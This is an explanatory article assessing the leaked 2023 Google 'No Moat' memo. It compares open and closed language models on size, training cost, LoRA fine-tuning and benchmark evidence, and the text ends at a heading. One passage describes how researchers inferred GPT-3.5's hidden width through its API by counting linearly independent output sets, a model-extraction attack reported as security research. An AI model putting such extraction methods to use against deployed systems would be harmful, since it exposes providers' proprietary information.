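# The "No Moat" memo's claim that open models are "pound-for-pound more capable"

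## What did the memo say, and where did it come from?

"We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" is an internal Google document about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A Google engineer wrote it in the spring of 2023, and it became public on 4 May of that year. The engineer argued that Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were both losing ground to people working with open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Closed models stay on their owners' computers, and people can use them only through the owner's product or paid interface. The engineer called open models "open source", although the licence of the main model he discussed barred commercial use.

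The word "moat" comes from investing. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) traced it to Buffett's comparison of a good business to a castle that needs protection from attackers. A moat might be a patent, a brand, a high cost of entry for newcomers, or the lower costs that come with size. In a 1999 article, Buffett put the most weight on "the durability of that advantage". A company can therefore have the best product on the market and still have no moat if rivals can match the product a few months later.

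### How the text became public

Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *‘We have no secret sauce’*, a report for Bloomberg, identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer. Sernau posted the document on an internal Google system in early April, and a person familiar with the matter told the reporters that employees had since shared it thousands of times. An anonymous individual later shared it on a public Discord server and gave permission to republish it. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, brought it to a wide audience when they published it through the consulting firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote that they had verified its authenticity and had not changed it except to reformat it and remove links to internal pages. They described the writer only as a researcher, a day before Bloomberg published the name.

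The leaked text probably differs slightly from the one Sernau first posted. He wrote in the body that "barely a month" had passed since the beginning of March, which fits a posting in early April, but the timeline at the end runs to 15 April. Patel and Ahmad reported no additions of their own, so Sernau or someone else at Google most likely updated the timeline after the first posting.

Sernau did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment and seems to have made no public statement about the memo since. The name appears a year later on *All Random Features Representations are Equivalent* (Sernau, Bonacina and Saurous, 2024), a mathematical paper about a sampling problem unrelated to the memo. The paper lists Sernau's affiliation as Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. If this is the same person, as seems likely, he was still with the company a year after the leak.

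### The famous sentence in its paragraph

Most people remember the memo's line that open models are "faster, more customizable, more private, and pound-for-pound more capable." The sentences around it change how it reads. Just before it, Sernau conceded that Google's models "still hold a slight edge in terms of quality", but added that the gap was closing very quickly. Just after it, he wrote that people outside Google were doing things "with $100 and 13B params" that Google struggled with "at $10M and 540B".

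"Params" are parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets inside a model. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size, so 13B means 13 billion. "Pound-for-pound" is a boxing phrase for skill after allowing for weight. Read in order, then, the three sentences amount to this: Google's models were still somewhat better outright, and the open ones were better for their size and price. (The $100 covers only the last and cheapest stage of training.)

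Elsewhere Sernau went further, writing that the best small models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". In spring 2023 most ChatGPT users got GPT-3.5, though OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March. Sernau never compared the open models with GPT-4, which appears in the memo only as a grader of other models' answers.

The memo's one chart shows scores given by GPT-4, and Sernau adapted it from the announcement of an open model called Vicuna. As Willison (2023) described it in *Leaked Google document* on the day of the leak, the chart sets ChatGPT's score at 100%. Google's own chatbot, Bard, scores 93%, and three open models of 13 billion parameters score 68%, 76% and 92% in turn. Sernau added the labels "2 weeks apart" and "1 week apart" to show how fast the open models were improving. The second label looks wrong. His timeline puts Vicuna's release on 19 March,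 six days after its predecessor, but the announcement's web address, which is included in the memo, contains the date 30 March. Progress from 76% to 92% in two and a half weeks would still be fast, if the grades mean what they appear to mean.

### The argument, step by step

Sernau's story begins with the leak of Meta's LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta launched LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and made the weights available only to researchers who applied for them, but by 3 March they had leaked. LLaMA was a base model, the product of the first and most expensive stage of training, before a model is taught to hold a conversation. The leak therefore gave outsiders, for free, the part they could least afford to make. Meta had trained LLaMA for a long time relative to its size, and Sernau considered it "quite capable" for a small model.

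Programmers adapted LLaMA in days. By 12 March one had it working on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, though it ran too slowly to be useful. The next day Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions, and another programmer, Eric Wang, showed how to repeat that training within hours on a single consumer graphics card. On 18 March Georgi Gerganov had LLaMA running at a practical speed on a MacBook, by storing each parameter with less precision. Sernau wrote that the barrier to entry had dropped to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

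The training in these cases was fine-tuning, which is further, much cheaper training of a base model on a smaller set of examples. Some of those examples came from closed models. Sernau noted that Vicuna's makers got around the restrictions on OpenAI's paid interface by using ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. He credited a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, with making the work cheap enough for individuals, and he thought Google was neglecting it.

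### How LoRA works

A language model consists largely of matrices, tables of numbers by which the computer multiplies its input. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every number in every table. With LoRA, the trainer freezes each original matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. For an input $x$ the output becomes

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The number $r$, the rank, is small, and the trainer chooses it. Suppose that $W$ is a 4-by-4 matrix and $r = 1$. Training might arrive at

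$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Eight trained numbers determine all sixteen entries of the correction, but they can't produce every possible correction, because every row of $BA$ has to be a multiple of the single row in $A$. For the input $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, multiplying by $A$ gives 1, and multiplying that by $B$ shifts the output by $(1, 2, 0, -1)$.

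The saving grows with the size of the matrix. LoRA trains $r(k+d)$ numbers instead of $kd$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 256 times fewer. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that the reduction can reach 10,000-fold across GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The memory needed for training fell only by a factor of three, because the frozen model still has to be loaded.

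*BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a later variant, explains that $B$ usually starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered base model. After training, the trainer can add $BA$ to $W$, and the finished model then runs no slower than the original. People could also share the small matrices without the base model, which in Sernau's view made the matrices independent of Meta's licence.

### From cheap updates to a business problem

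Sernau then argues that the improvements stack. One person can teach the model to follow instructions, another can then add dialogue, and a third can add tool use. Each correction has a low rank, but their sum can have a higher one. In the example above, adding a second correction built on a different row would give a total of rank 2, and four corrections could together produce any change to the matrix. For the 4,096-column matrix, it would take at least 512 corrections of rank 8.

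The algebra is right, but a higher rank lets the weights change in more ways and does not necessarily make the model better. Updates that different people train for different purposes may conflict. Sernau's evidence was the calendar of releases and the chart, and he presented no measurement of a model built from many stacked updates.

He concluded from stacking that a large model's lead in capability will not last if developers can improve small ones more quickly. This conclusion gave the memo its force inside a company with very large models. An update to a model of a popular size cost about $100 and took less than a day, and so many people were producing updates that he expected the accumulated gains to outweigh a small model's initial disadvantage. A giant model takes long to retrain, and retraining from scratch discards whatever others have built on the old version.

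This is the weakest step in the argument. It assumes that fine-tuning can keep adding ability to a small model, rather than bringing out what the base model already has. It also assumes that only small models can be updated cheaply, although LoRA's inventors had demonstrated the technique on a model with 175 billion parameters. Google could have applied LoRA to its largest models, as Sernau partly concedes when he complains that the company underused it.

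Finally, he argued that people would not pay for a restricted model when free, unrestricted ones were "comparable in quality". Model size does not matter to this step, because people who rent a chatbot do not know or care how many parameters it has. The business conclusion therefore requires open models to be about as good as restricted ones, not just better for their size.

Sernau argued that secrecy would not protect Google, because its researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking what they knew with them. He wanted the company to work with outside developers and publish the weights of some of its small models, even though this meant giving up some control over their use. He cited Chrome and Android as examples of how Google had come to own platforms that others build on. He thought Meta was the one clear winner so far, since it could adopt whatever people built on LLaMA. He wrote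 that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance.

Sernau cited image generation as a precedent, arguing that the open model Stable Diffusion had quickly overtaken OpenAI's closed Dall-E in cultural influence. He was more careful about this parallel than many who later quoted him, writing that it "remains to be seen" whether language models would go the same way.

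### Whose opinion it was

Later accounts often present the memo as a statement by Google. Quartz, in an article on the Chinese company DeepSeek, called the memo an email "from Google", summarised it as describing open models as "often better anyway", and concluded that DeepSeek had proved "Google prophetic". The memo contains no such claim about quality, and Google never adopted the memo as its position. The headline over the report by Love and colleagues also called a senior software engineer a "top Google engineer" and had him "admit" that the company was falling behind.

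The byline names Patel and Ahmad, so a reader who takes the citation from the top of the page will credit the memo's argument to them. They tried to prevent this in their introduction, where they described the memo as "only the opinion of a Google employee" and added that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it.

In *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*, an interview released two months later, on 10 July 2023, Nilay Patel (2023) asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether the memo was real. Hassabis thought it was. He said that Google engineers often write such documents, that one sometimes leaks, and that they are "just opinions." He had not read this one in detail, but he disagreed with its conclusions. Roth, in *That Google memo about having ‘no moat’ in AI was real*, took his answer as apparent confirmation that the document was genuine.

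Hassabis's reply is a thin rebuttal because it did not address LoRA, the cost of updates or the quality of small models. He pointed to Google and DeepMind's record of breakthroughs, which he expected to continue, and to the danger that people with bad intentions could adapt a powerful model once its weights were public. When Patel asked whether that record was the moat, Hassabis said he did not really think in terms of moats but was "an incredibly competitive person".

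## What does "pound-for-pound more capable" mean, and was it true in 2023?

For language models, "pound-for-pound" could mean that an open model scores higher than a closed model of the same size, or that it matches the score of a larger closed model. Anyone who knows both sizes can test either claim. Sernau was largely right about the older closed models whose sizes were public, though Meta deserves most of the credit. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether he was right about ChatGPT, because its size was not public.

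Another possible reading of the phrase, score per parameter, gives absurd results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on subjects from the humanities to the sciences, with four possible answers per question, so guessing earns about 25%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists MMLU scores of 35.2 for LLaMA-7B and 47.0 for LLaMA-13B. That is 5.0 and 3.6 points per billion parameters, so the weaker model ranks higher. A model with one billion parameters that guessed at random would beat both, with about 25. Subtracting the 25 points for guessing puts LLaMA-13B ahead, by 1.7 to 1.5, but the much stronger LLaMA-65B then gets only 0.6. Scores can't exceed 100 however large the model is, so a large model can hardly ever do well on this measure.

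### LLaMA against models of known size

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's models with several closed models whose makers had disclosed their sizes, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM, and Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned. Training text is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Access | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU score |
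|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | open | 13B | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-65B | open | 65B | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 63.4 |
| Chinchilla | closed | 70B | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.5 |
| GPT-3 | closed | 175B | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 43.9 |
| Gopher | closed | 280B | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 60.0 |
| PaLM | closed | 540B | 0.78 trillion | 1.4 | 69.3 |

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, a model 13 times its size, on MMLU and on five of the seven common-sense tests for which the LLaMA paper gives both models' scores. But GPT-3 dated from 2020, and its successor GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 on MMLU, according to Zheng and colleagues.

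LLaMA-65B beat PaLM on five of seven common-sense tests, but PaLM did better on MMLU and solved more of a set of school mathematics problems (56.5% against 50.9%). LLaMA-65B is an eighth of PaLM's size, so these close results are good evidence for Sernau's claim. However, Sernau himself compared 13B with 540B, and LLaMA-13B was far behind PaLM, trailing by 22 points on MMLU and solving only 17.8% of the mathematics problems.

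Results are mixed for models of roughly equal size. LLaMA-65B beat a 62B version of PaLM on MMLU by 63.4 to 53.7, but a 62B version that Google trained for longer scored 62.8. Chinchilla beat LLaMA-65B on MMLU but lost to it on all five common-sense tests with scores for both models. Touvron and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-65B may have trailed on MMLU because they used only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while developers of the closed models used up to two terabytes of books. They took the closed models' scores from the developers' own papers, so small differences may reflect how each team ran the tests.

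### Why a small model can match a larger one

The computation needed to train a model, $C$, depends on its number of parameters, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

A developer with a fixed budget can therefore have a larger model or more text, but not both. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes how DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best split. DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should increase at the same rate, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers had been building models far too large for the amount of text they used. To test this, DeepMind used the same budget as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.5 points on MMLU. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes Gopher and GPT-3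 as undertrained.

Meta trained its smaller models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. By the formula, training LLaMA-13B took about $7.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a quarter of GPT-3's total. Under DeepMind's rule, the best model for that much computation would have had about 25 billion parameters and been trained on 510 billion tokens. It would in theory have scored a little higher, but running it would have taken about twice the memory. Touvron and colleagues chose the smaller model because the rule covers only training, and running a popular model may take more computation than training it did. They found that a 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens. LLaMA-13B could run on a single graphics processor (GPU), which is a large part of why hobbyists could use it at all.

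### Who made the small models good

Meta had done all this before the weights leaked. Sernau acknowledged this, but he gave most of the credit to the people who fine-tuned LLaMA. Zheng and colleagues' scores for 13B models don't support that. LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 on MMLU before any fine-tuning. Alpaca-13B scored 48.1 and Vicuna-13B 52.1, so the best of this fine-tuning added about 5 points to a model that started 23 points behind GPT-3.5.

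The 7B models are a partial exception, since Vicuna's training data raised LLaMA-7B from 35.2 to 47.1 on MMLU. MMLU also doesn't measure most of what fine-tuning is for, which is making a model follow instructions and hold a conversation. Still, the base model already had the advantage over GPT-3 at 13B. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on open models, replied to the memo in Interconnects' *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*. He similarly attributed the recent progress mainly to a better base model, with "a sprinkle of creativity" in the fine-tuning.

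### What the $100 leaves out

The memo compares $10M with $100, a ratio of 100,000 to 1, but the $100 pays only for fine-tuning. Sernau did not explain what the $10M covered, though the 540B parameter count beside it suggests PaLM.

A fairer comparison would include the cost of the base model. On 5 May 2023, the day after the memo appeared, MosaicML, which Databricks later bought, released MPT-7B, an open model it had trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* reports that the model matched LLaMA-7B in quality and cost about $200,000 to train, for 440 GPUs running for nine and a half days at $2 an hour each. Fine-tuned versions cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars more.

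If the amount of text stays the same, training cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters. A rough estimate for a 13B model is then

$$\$200{,}000 \times \frac{13}{7} \approx \$370{,}000, \qquad \frac{\$10{,}000{,}000}{\$370{,}000} \approx 27$$

So the ratio falls from 100,000 to 1 to about 27 to 1. Meta's records give a similar ratio of 30 to 1, since training LLaMA-13B took 135,168 GPU-hours, which would cost about $340,000 at MosaicML's price of $2.50 an hour for that type of GPU. These estimates cover a single successful run and exclude salaries and failed experiments. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the whole LLaMA family took 2,048 GPUs about five months. At the same price, that would cost around $18 million, more than Sernau's figure for Google.

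In the memo's defence, $100 is the right figure for predicting how many people will join in, because people who download the weights pay only that, whatever Meta spent. But Google had also already paid for its base model, and could have fine-tuned it for far less than $10M. Outsiders could keep up only as long as some company kept paying for base models and releasing the weights.

### The unknown size of ChatGPT

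None of these comparisons involves the models behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-3.5 and explicitly withheld the size of GPT-4 in its technical report. Many people assumed that GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, and *Opportunities for Retrieval and Tool Augmented Large Language Models in Scientific Facilities* (2023) stated this as a fact. If that were true, Vicuna-13B would have been not very far behind a model about 13 times its size on some tests.

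In March 2024 two research teams showed how to get a clue to a model's size through OpenAI's paid API. A language model's last step turns a list of $d$ numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 100,000 entries for OpenAI's models. The number $d$ is the model's width. Because this step only multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, at most $d$ sets of scores can be independent, and every further set is a weighted sum of those. Researchers can therefore find $d$ by collecting sets of scores until new ones are all weighted sums of earlier ones, then counting the independent sets.

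Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 and found that the number of linearly independent outputs levelled off a little above 4,600. Errors in the data can only raise this number, and designers usually choose powers of two, so the researchers estimate the model's width at 4,096. Most known models of that width, including LLaMA-7B, have about 7 billion parameters. LLaMA-13B is wider, at 5,120.

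Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured GPT-3.5's width by a very similar method. OpenAI confirmed that their number was correct and asked them not to publish it. The method therefore works on GPT-3.5, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the figure of 4,096.

If GPT-3.5 had about 7 billion parameters in spring 2023, Sernau's claim was false in the comparison that mattered most. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 on MMLU and would have been about half the size of Vicuna-13B, which scored 52.1. But the 7 billion figure may not apply to spring 2023, because Finlayson and colleagues tested the version that OpenAI was offering in February 2024, and OpenAI may have replaced a larger model with a smaller one by then. GPT-3.5 may also have been a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. In that case,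 7 billion would be the number of active parameters, and the total could be much higher.

With a mixture of experts, a pound-for-pound comparison depends on whether one counts active or total parameters. The active count largely determines how much computation each token takes, and the total determines how much memory the model needs. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that the total also better predicts how many obscure facts a model can recall. Li used such facts to estimate the sizes of closed models, which the leading companies still do not disclose. The estimates can be off by a factor of three in either direction, which is too imprecise to settle most pound-for-pound comparisons.

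### PaLM 2

Google announced PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM, on 10 May 2023, six days after the memo became public. CNBC reported from internal documents that it had 340 billion parameters, down from PaLM's 540 billion. *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*, Computing's article on CNBC's findings, reports that the training text grew from 780 billion tokens to 3.6 trillion. If these figures are right, PaLM 2 was trained on nearly 11 tokens per parameter, up from 1.4 for PaLM, and took almost three times as much computation to train despite being smaller. Google's *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023) cautions that progress is not as simple as "bigger is better".

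Lambert thought Sernau could not have known PaLM 2 was coming. According to Lambert, the new model was supposedly smaller than PaLM and much better, because companies had begun to spend more on data and training to save on running costs. Meta had made the same choice with LLaMA. This is a strong objection to the memo, because it means closed labs were also getting more capability from a given size, and in the same way, by training smaller models for longer, which did not require publishing the weights.

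### Faster, more customizable, more private

Sernau mostly used "faster" to describe the pace of development, since he wrote that outsiders were getting results in weeks, not months. He was right about fine-tuning, but not about base models. MPT-7B trained in under ten days, but MosaicML described the release as the culmination of two years of work. Interconnects adds that a cluster of launch dates is poor evidence of acceleration, because projects that began long before can finish in the same week. Open models were not always quick to run, either. The memo's example of a model on a phone produced five tokens a second, which is about as fast as people read. Google also had a version of PaLM 2 for phones, called Gecko (Ghahramani, 2023, *Introducing PaLM 2*).

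The claim that open models were "more customizable" held up better. Anyone with the weights could retrain a model for purposes its maker had never considered. MosaicML, for example, fine-tuned MPT-7B on fiction to make a version that could read all of *The Great Gatsby*, about 68,000 tokens, and write an epilogue. GPT-4 could handle 8,000 tokens at the time, or 32,000 in a special version. Businesses had less freedom than hobbyists, because Meta's licence ruled out commercial use of LLaMA. MosaicML allowed commercial use of the base MPT-7B but not of the chat version, which Willison noted it had trained on OpenAI data. Lambert doubted that most people would fine-tune anything. He expected Google to offer more useful personal assistants, because it already had so much information about its users.

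Open models could also be more private, regardless of how good they were, because people could run them on their own computers without sending their text to anyone. LLaMA was small enough to run on a good laptop. The closed chatbots of 2023 could not match this privacy, since every question went to the company's servers. People who rented a server to run an open model gained less privacy, since they had to trust the server's owner.

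## How close were the open models of 2023 to ChatGPT and GPT-4?

In short conversations, the best open models of spring 2023 came fairly close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. But they were far behind it in factual knowledge and mathematics, and even further behind GPT-4. Sernau still considered the best of them largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT. His main evidence was three tests, of Vicuna, Koala and Open Assistant, which measured whose answers a judge preferred, not how many were correct.

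### Vicuna's 92%

The Vicuna Team (2023), a group of students and professors from several universities, had GPT-4 write questions in eight categories, including role-play, estimation and coding. They chose ten from each category and collected answers from Vicuna-13B, ChatGPT, Bard, Alpaca and LLaMA. They then gave GPT-4 Vicuna's answer alongside one other model's and had it score each out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna scored 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

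The 92% is a ratio of average marks, 8.0 for Vicuna and 8.7 for ChatGPT, and doesn't mean that Vicuna could do 92% of what ChatGPT could. Even LLaMA-13B, a base model, averaged 6.4 on the same scale. The marks also depended on the opponent, since Vicuna got 704 points when graded alongside Alpaca and only 638 alongside ChatGPT.

The team reported no direct comparison of ChatGPT with the other three models. The memo's chart seems to get their scores by comparing each one with Vicuna and then scaling by Vicuna's result against ChatGPT. For LLaMA-13B, this gives

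$$\frac{513}{694} \times \frac{638}{693} \approx 0.68$$

which is the 68% in the chart. The same calculation reproduces the figures for Alpaca and Bard.

The Vicuna Team called their evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. Sernau called the method "suspect" in the text that Patel and Ahmad published, but he still used the chart.

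In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues, who included most of Vicuna's makers, examined GPT-4 as a judge more carefully. They showed it pairs of similar answers in both orders, and its verdicts were consistent only 65% of the time. When its verdicts differed, it usually favoured the first answer. In one case it preferred GPT-3.5's answer to Vicuna's until the researchers swapped the order. It also accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the researchers gave it a reference solution.

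GPT-4 was still a reasonable substitute for human judges. With ties excluded, it agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Using people instead might not have changed the result much, and Sernau's other two tests did use people.

### Koala and Open Assistant

Koala was a 13B model from Berkeley. Sernau reported that users preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than 50% of the time, but he didn't give the number of users or questions. His heading for this result, "Real Humans Can't Tell the Difference Between a 13B Open Model and ChatGPT", doesn't follow from it. For example, if ChatGPT won 45% of the comparisons, Koala won 25%, and 30% were ties, users would have preferred Koala or had no preference 55% of the time, even though ChatGPT won almost twice as often. Sernau conceded that ChatGPT held a slight edge in this test.

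Over 13,500 volunteers in the Open Assistant project wrote and rated conversations for training chatbots. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) compared the project's 12B model with GPT-3.5 on 22 prompts. They hid the models' names, randomised the order of the answers, and collected 7,042 comparisons from 348 submissions. Excluding ties, the open model won 48.3% of the comparisons and GPT-3.5 won 51.7%.

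The open model's share of wins varied greatly between prompts. GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to build a bomb, to predict the winner of a street fight between Joe Biden and Joe Rogan, or to rate a painkiller out of 10. The open model answered all three, and raters preferred its answers by at least 72% to 28% on each. Without these three prompts, its overall share of wins falls from 48% to about 44%.

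On a question about a faulty program, by contrast, GPT-3.5 found the error while the open model wrongly blamed the indentation, and raters preferred GPT-3.5 by 214 votes to 27. Raters may have had good reasons to dislike refusals, but a model more willing to answer is not necessarily more capable.

Kilcher and colleagues gave a margin of error of 1.28 percentage points, calculated as if every vote were independent. But the thousands of votes covered only 22 prompts, so they give little information about how the models would do on others. The open model's share of the wins ranged from 8% to 95% across the prompts with published results. Allowing for that spread gives a margin of roughly 12 points, which is too wide to distinguish a near tie from a clear lead for either model. The researchers also recruited raters through social media and the project's own Discord server, so some raters may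 have shared the tastes of the volunteers who wrote the training data.

Sernau titled his entry on this result "Open Source RLHF at ChatGPT Levels". In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's ratings to train a model to give answers people prefer. However, Kilcher and colleagues had only fine-tuned the tested model on example conversations, without RLHF. Their RLHF models were still unfinished.

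### What users found

Willison thought the memo was the most interesting thing he had read about language models in a while, but he was less impressed by its comparisons. In Latent Space's *No Moat*, a podcast recorded on the day of the leak, he said people had hyped the open models a little. He thought none was quite at GPT-3.5's level, though they were "within spitting distance in some respects". Vicuna was the best model he had run on his own hardware, but when he asked the version on his phone about himself, its answer falsely claimed that he had invented a "bear or bunny pattern" for living.

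Other people who tried the models had similar experiences. One found Vicuna not obviously worse than GPT-3.5 at short conversations but had not tried it on technical tasks. Another could not get any open model to write the kind of coherent Python module that ChatGPT usually got right on the first attempt. One of the models ended Python blocks with curly braces, which are not part of Python's block syntax.

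The models also differed on simple arithmetic. leromarinvit (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" (SemiAnalysis)*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, asked several open models for 3 × 4 × 5. Some got it right, but Koala answered 3,000, and Open Assistant's 12B model called the question malformed and replied that 4 × 5 is 20. Another reader found that ChatGPT and Bard both gave the right answer but then denied that 3 × 4 is greater than 5. These are anecdotes, and the closed models made elementary mistakes too, but the results suggest that the open models' weaknesses showed up mainly when someone could check the answer.

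### The Berkeley imitation study

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) appeared three weeks after the leak. It cited the memo, under Patel and Ahmad's names, as an example of a growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage, and it systematically tested the evidence for that belief. Seven of the paper's eight researchers had also worked on Koala.

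Vicuna and Koala were imitation models, meaning open models fine-tuned on a stronger closed model's answers. Gudibande and colleagues made their own by training GPT-2 and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly posted online by users. Then 71 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority view. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

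The researchers were surprised by how good the models seemed, then tested them on questions with known answers. Broadly imitating ChatGPT did not improve scores on MMLU, a coding test or Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, and some scores fell. Adding more imitation data did not help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The researchers also tried narrow imitation. They took ten questions from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar ones with answers. The scores on Natural Questions were as follows.

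| Training | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation of ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow imitation on similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, 11 points higher than the 13B model before imitation training. Broad imitation widened that gap, while narrow imitation reduced it by 7 points.

The crowd workers missed this weakness because the models had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained on the most imitation data and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The base model used an authoritative tone in 57% of its answers, while that model and ChatGPT both used one in 98%.

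Workers could see these features at a glance, but checking the facts took time or expertise. For example, when asked how one machine-learning method improved on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues had left coding prompts out of the human test because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. The trends were the same when GPT-4 did the rating.

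The fall from 20 to 15 probably overstates how much knowledge the model lost. Answers on Natural Questions are correct only if they match the expected words exactly, so a model trained to chat may lose points for a correct but wordy reply. Some of the gain from narrow training may also come from learning to answer in a few words. The researchers suspected a conflict between conversational training and the format of the tests. But this conflict can't explain why the imitation models failed to gain on any of the tests, including the coding one.

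The narrow result supports Sernau's claim that open models were more customizable. A business that wanted a model for one kind of question could get much of the way to ChatGPT's accuracy with a few thousand examples and a 13B model, which commercially threatens a company that sells general-purpose access. The result doesn't extend to a chatbot that has to answer whatever people ask. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly from LLaMA-13B would take an imitation dataset closer in size to the text used to train a base model, which would no longer be cheap.

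*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* argued that a company with a much better base model could keep its moat, but one that relied on its own data to fine-tune a widely available model was easier to copy. The paper acknowledged that its experiments did not include RLHF and that ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training.

### Chat and knowledge compared

Zheng and colleagues' scores measure each part of the gap. They tested models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and uses GPT-4 to mark each answer out of 10. The last two rows below give the share of the gap between LLaMA-13B and each closed model that Vicuna's fine-tuning removed.

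| | MT-Bench (chat) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 2.61 | 47.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 52.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 86.4 |
| Share of gap to GPT-3.5 closed | 71% | 22% |
| Share of gap to GPT-4 closed | 59% | 13% |

For example, the share of the chat gap to GPT-3.5 is

$$\frac{6.39 - 2.61}{7.94 - 2.61} = \frac{3.78}{5.33} \approx 71\%$$

Fine-tuning thus closed most of the gap with GPT-3.5 in conversation, but less than a quarter of the gap in knowledge. However, GPT-4 assigned the chat scores, and it has the biases described above. It may also favour its own answers, since its win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure.

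MT-Bench also shows how much Vicuna's 92% depended on the test. Zheng and colleagues designed its questions to be challenging and to separate the models. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench is 80% of GPT-3.5's, and LLaMA's is 33%, compared with 68% in the memo's chart.

The results by subject match what users noticed. Zheng and colleagues calculated each model's win rate, or how often it beat the others in their comparison. Vicuna's win rate was only about 6 percentage points below GPT-3.5's in the humanities and in science, but 18 points below in coding and 46 points below in mathematics.

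Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised MMLU scores, while Gudibande and colleagues had found no gain. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, because Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna on up to 370 million tokens and saw larger gains with more data. It can't explain all of it, since their 7B model gained about 9 points from 184 million tokens, not much more than the most Gudibande and colleagues used. The two teams probably also trained or tested their models differently. Even after fine-tuning, nearly four-fifths of the 13B Vicuna model's knowledge gap to GPT-3.5 remained.

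### Why GPT-4 still mattered

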